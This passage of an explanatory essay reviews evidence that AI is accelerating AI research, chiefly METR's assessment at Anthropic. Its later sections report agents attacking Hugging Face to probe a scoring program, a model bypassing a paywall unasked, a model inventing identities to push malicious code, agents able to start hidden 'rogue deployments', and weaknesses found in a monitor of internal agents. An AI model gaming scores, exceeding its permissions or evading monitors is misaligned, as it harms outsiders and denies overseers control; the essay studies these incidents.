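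In one early scenario, a mathematician asks an AI for a proof and dies because he didn't specify that he wanted to stay alive. This is less of a worry with a model trained on millions of books about people, because it can infer what he left out. It might still give his wish to live no weight, as Bostrom pointed out about superintelligence in general.

The surviving part of the early mechanism is the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported how much code each of its engineers merged into the company's shared code. The amount stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

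Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in a note that the figure still made it plausible that Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled their productivity.

Yudkowsky pictured a stage at which the AI does a significant share of the work while people supply nearly all the creativity. This describes Anthropic in 2026 reasonably well, although he arrived at the idea differently and was thinking of a single program.

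### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the strength of this loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Until then, people outside the AI companies had relied almost entirely on what the companies chose to announce.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR also examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and records of how much Anthropic's staff used AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

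METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence it had seen, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

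The result depends on the baseline. The earlier period is only nineteen months long, and METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth may have been unusually slow during it. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the figure of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models gave a figure of 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

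The index also covers the tasks that are easiest to check. A model can get much better at problems with a definite answer while improving more slowly at choosing which problem to work on. METR was unsure how far its finding applied to broader and vaguer tasks.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

An acceleration is evidence for the loop only if AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace would have reached about 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

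This is the least certain of the main figures. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The podcast host Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. This argument by elimination depends on how complete the list of alternatives is, and outsiders can't inspect the list.

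Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of how much AI raised their productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little thought into them and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

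Suppose a research project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes about 54% as long as before, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast. The even split is invented, but the example shows how the computing bottleneck can limit a company to a roughly twofold gain even when individuals code 12 times as fast.

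METR nevertheless found no sign of a bottleneck in computing power, data or new ideas that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and that it was not confident in its final view.

The staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". This falls far short of the self-improving seed AI envisioned in 1999. Research could speed up further, because people still do the work that is hardest to hand over to AI.

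### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's conclusions depended on the missing parts, and METR could say so. The full version was about a hundred pages long.

In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable defense if the danger is a race, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the claim that the case for slowing the race depends on.

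Some smaller points also affect how far to trust the result. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions.

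However, METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the company's August report. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

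Anthropic set that threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that overall progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it.

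### Whether this is an explosion

Doubling the pace of progress is not in itself a runaway. If Anthropic continued at exactly twice its old pace, it would reach in 2036 what it would otherwise have reached in 2046, but its progress would never accelerate further.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Yudkowsky's 1996 series gives a similar figure. Suppose Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in one year, and the pace doubles again with each further two years' worth. The next two years' worth then takes six months, the one after that takes three, and all the rest together take another three, for a total of one year.

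So far growth rates have clearly stepped up only once, which isn't enough to establish a series of increases. METR saw indications that some growth rates had recently risen again, which is what someone worried about compounding would look for. But Ord's theorem implies that no stretch of past data can prove that growth will go to infinity.

The technology writer Ramez Naam looked for an intelligence explosion in September 2026 and did not find one. On his reading, OpenAI's models had made no progress on the company's real research tasks. Epoch AI's index of released models had also risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024.

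The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models refute this, but including them made only a small difference, raising Anthropic's published estimate for its own models from 1.7 to about 1.9. Whether the estimate covers Anthropic or the whole industry matters more, since METR's figure for all developers was only 1.4. Naam and METR can therefore both be right, because Anthropic may have sped up a good deal while the industry sped up much less, especially if part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its own potential.

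Revenue is an even less reliable sign, because the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate when no single company's does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a bigger part of it. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5 times a year, and another starts with 1 and grows 10 times a year, their total grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.4 times in the third.

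Naam's case is strong evidence that no hard take-off was under way in September, but weaker evidence about the following years, since the believers of 2000 had always said that little would be visible below the threshold. METR's finding makes that reply somewhat more credible than it was in the days of Deep Blue, because a feedback has now been measured and people can follow its growth. If AI keeps taking over research tasks for several more years and the pace stays at about twice the old one, the reply will have been fairly tested and will have failed.

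In interviews that Severin Field and colleagues published in March 2026, 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more doubtful about explosive growth than company researchers. Those at the companies know things that others don't, but they also work among people who believe in the project, and the interviews can't separate the two influences.

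In September 2026, more than twenty researchers warned that the pace of AI progress could become uncontrollable. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI claims to be "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

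In 2000 it was easy to dismiss the warning as the concern of a mailing list, but the names now attached to it make that hard. The extrapolation is no more certain than Vinge's was, though it improves on his by starting from a trend in what AI can do instead of the speed of chips. Recent forecasters have also underestimated the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

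### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The fourth premise of the extinction argument is that an AI's goals will be lethal unless its makers take great care. Until recently, nobody could test any part of this premise. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) did several harmful things no one had asked them to do.

The most serious incident was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Amodei cited when he called for a slower pace. METR investigated it and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the program that scored their work operated, and less to steal the correct answers.

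This is quite close to what Omohundro and Yudkowsky had predicted. The agents were given a task with a score, not the goal of attacking a company. Knowing how the scoring works helps with almost any such task, just as more computing power would help the chess robot. The agents did not give enough weight to the interests of the computers' owners to hold back.

However, the fault arose differently from how the early writers feared. In the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, programmers write down the wrong supergoal, but OpenAI's programmers wrote down no such goal. Training rewards a model for whatever raises its score, so after millions of scored exercises it may have developed a lasting goal of scoring well, or only a habit of pushing past obstacles. These look the same from the outside but would lead to different behaviour later. An agent with a lasting goal has a reason to behave well until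 it is strong enough, while one with a bad habit will show it at the first opportunity, when people can still correct it.

The agents' goal, a high score on one test, was also small and ended with the test. The premise requires goals that would lead a far more powerful machine to kill people. The attack shows that agents will harm outsiders for a trivial goal, which is bad enough, but it doesn't show that they have a large one. It does show that training on human writing isn't enough to make an AI respect ordinary limits, because the agents broke into a company's computers even though they could certainly have explained why that is wrong.

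Nearly 500 of the agents did not take part. If all the agents were copies of the same model, as they often are in a single evaluation, then copies do not always go wrong together. That mildly supports the hope that some machines will restrain others, though what happened required only some of the agents to take part.

Other incidents that year were smaller. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude bypassed a paywall, without being asked to, to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia for an internal statistics project. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute found no evidence of harm outside the test. In both cases the model had a limited aim and used means that its makers would have forbidden.

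METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This conclusion is tentative, and a small group of runaway agents would be far from able to override everyone else. But the study concerns systems that people were already using to help with AI research.

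These incidents count against the strictest form of the fifth premise, that the first serious mistake is also the last. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that foolish plans would appear as harmless errors in the laboratory before they became dangerous. Errors did appear early, but some caused harm and some occurred outside the laboratory. The companies could stop the agents, study their actions and train the next models differently. Bostrom had said that this kind of trial and error would be unavailable in the final case.

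METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and they found several in the version in use until 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this.
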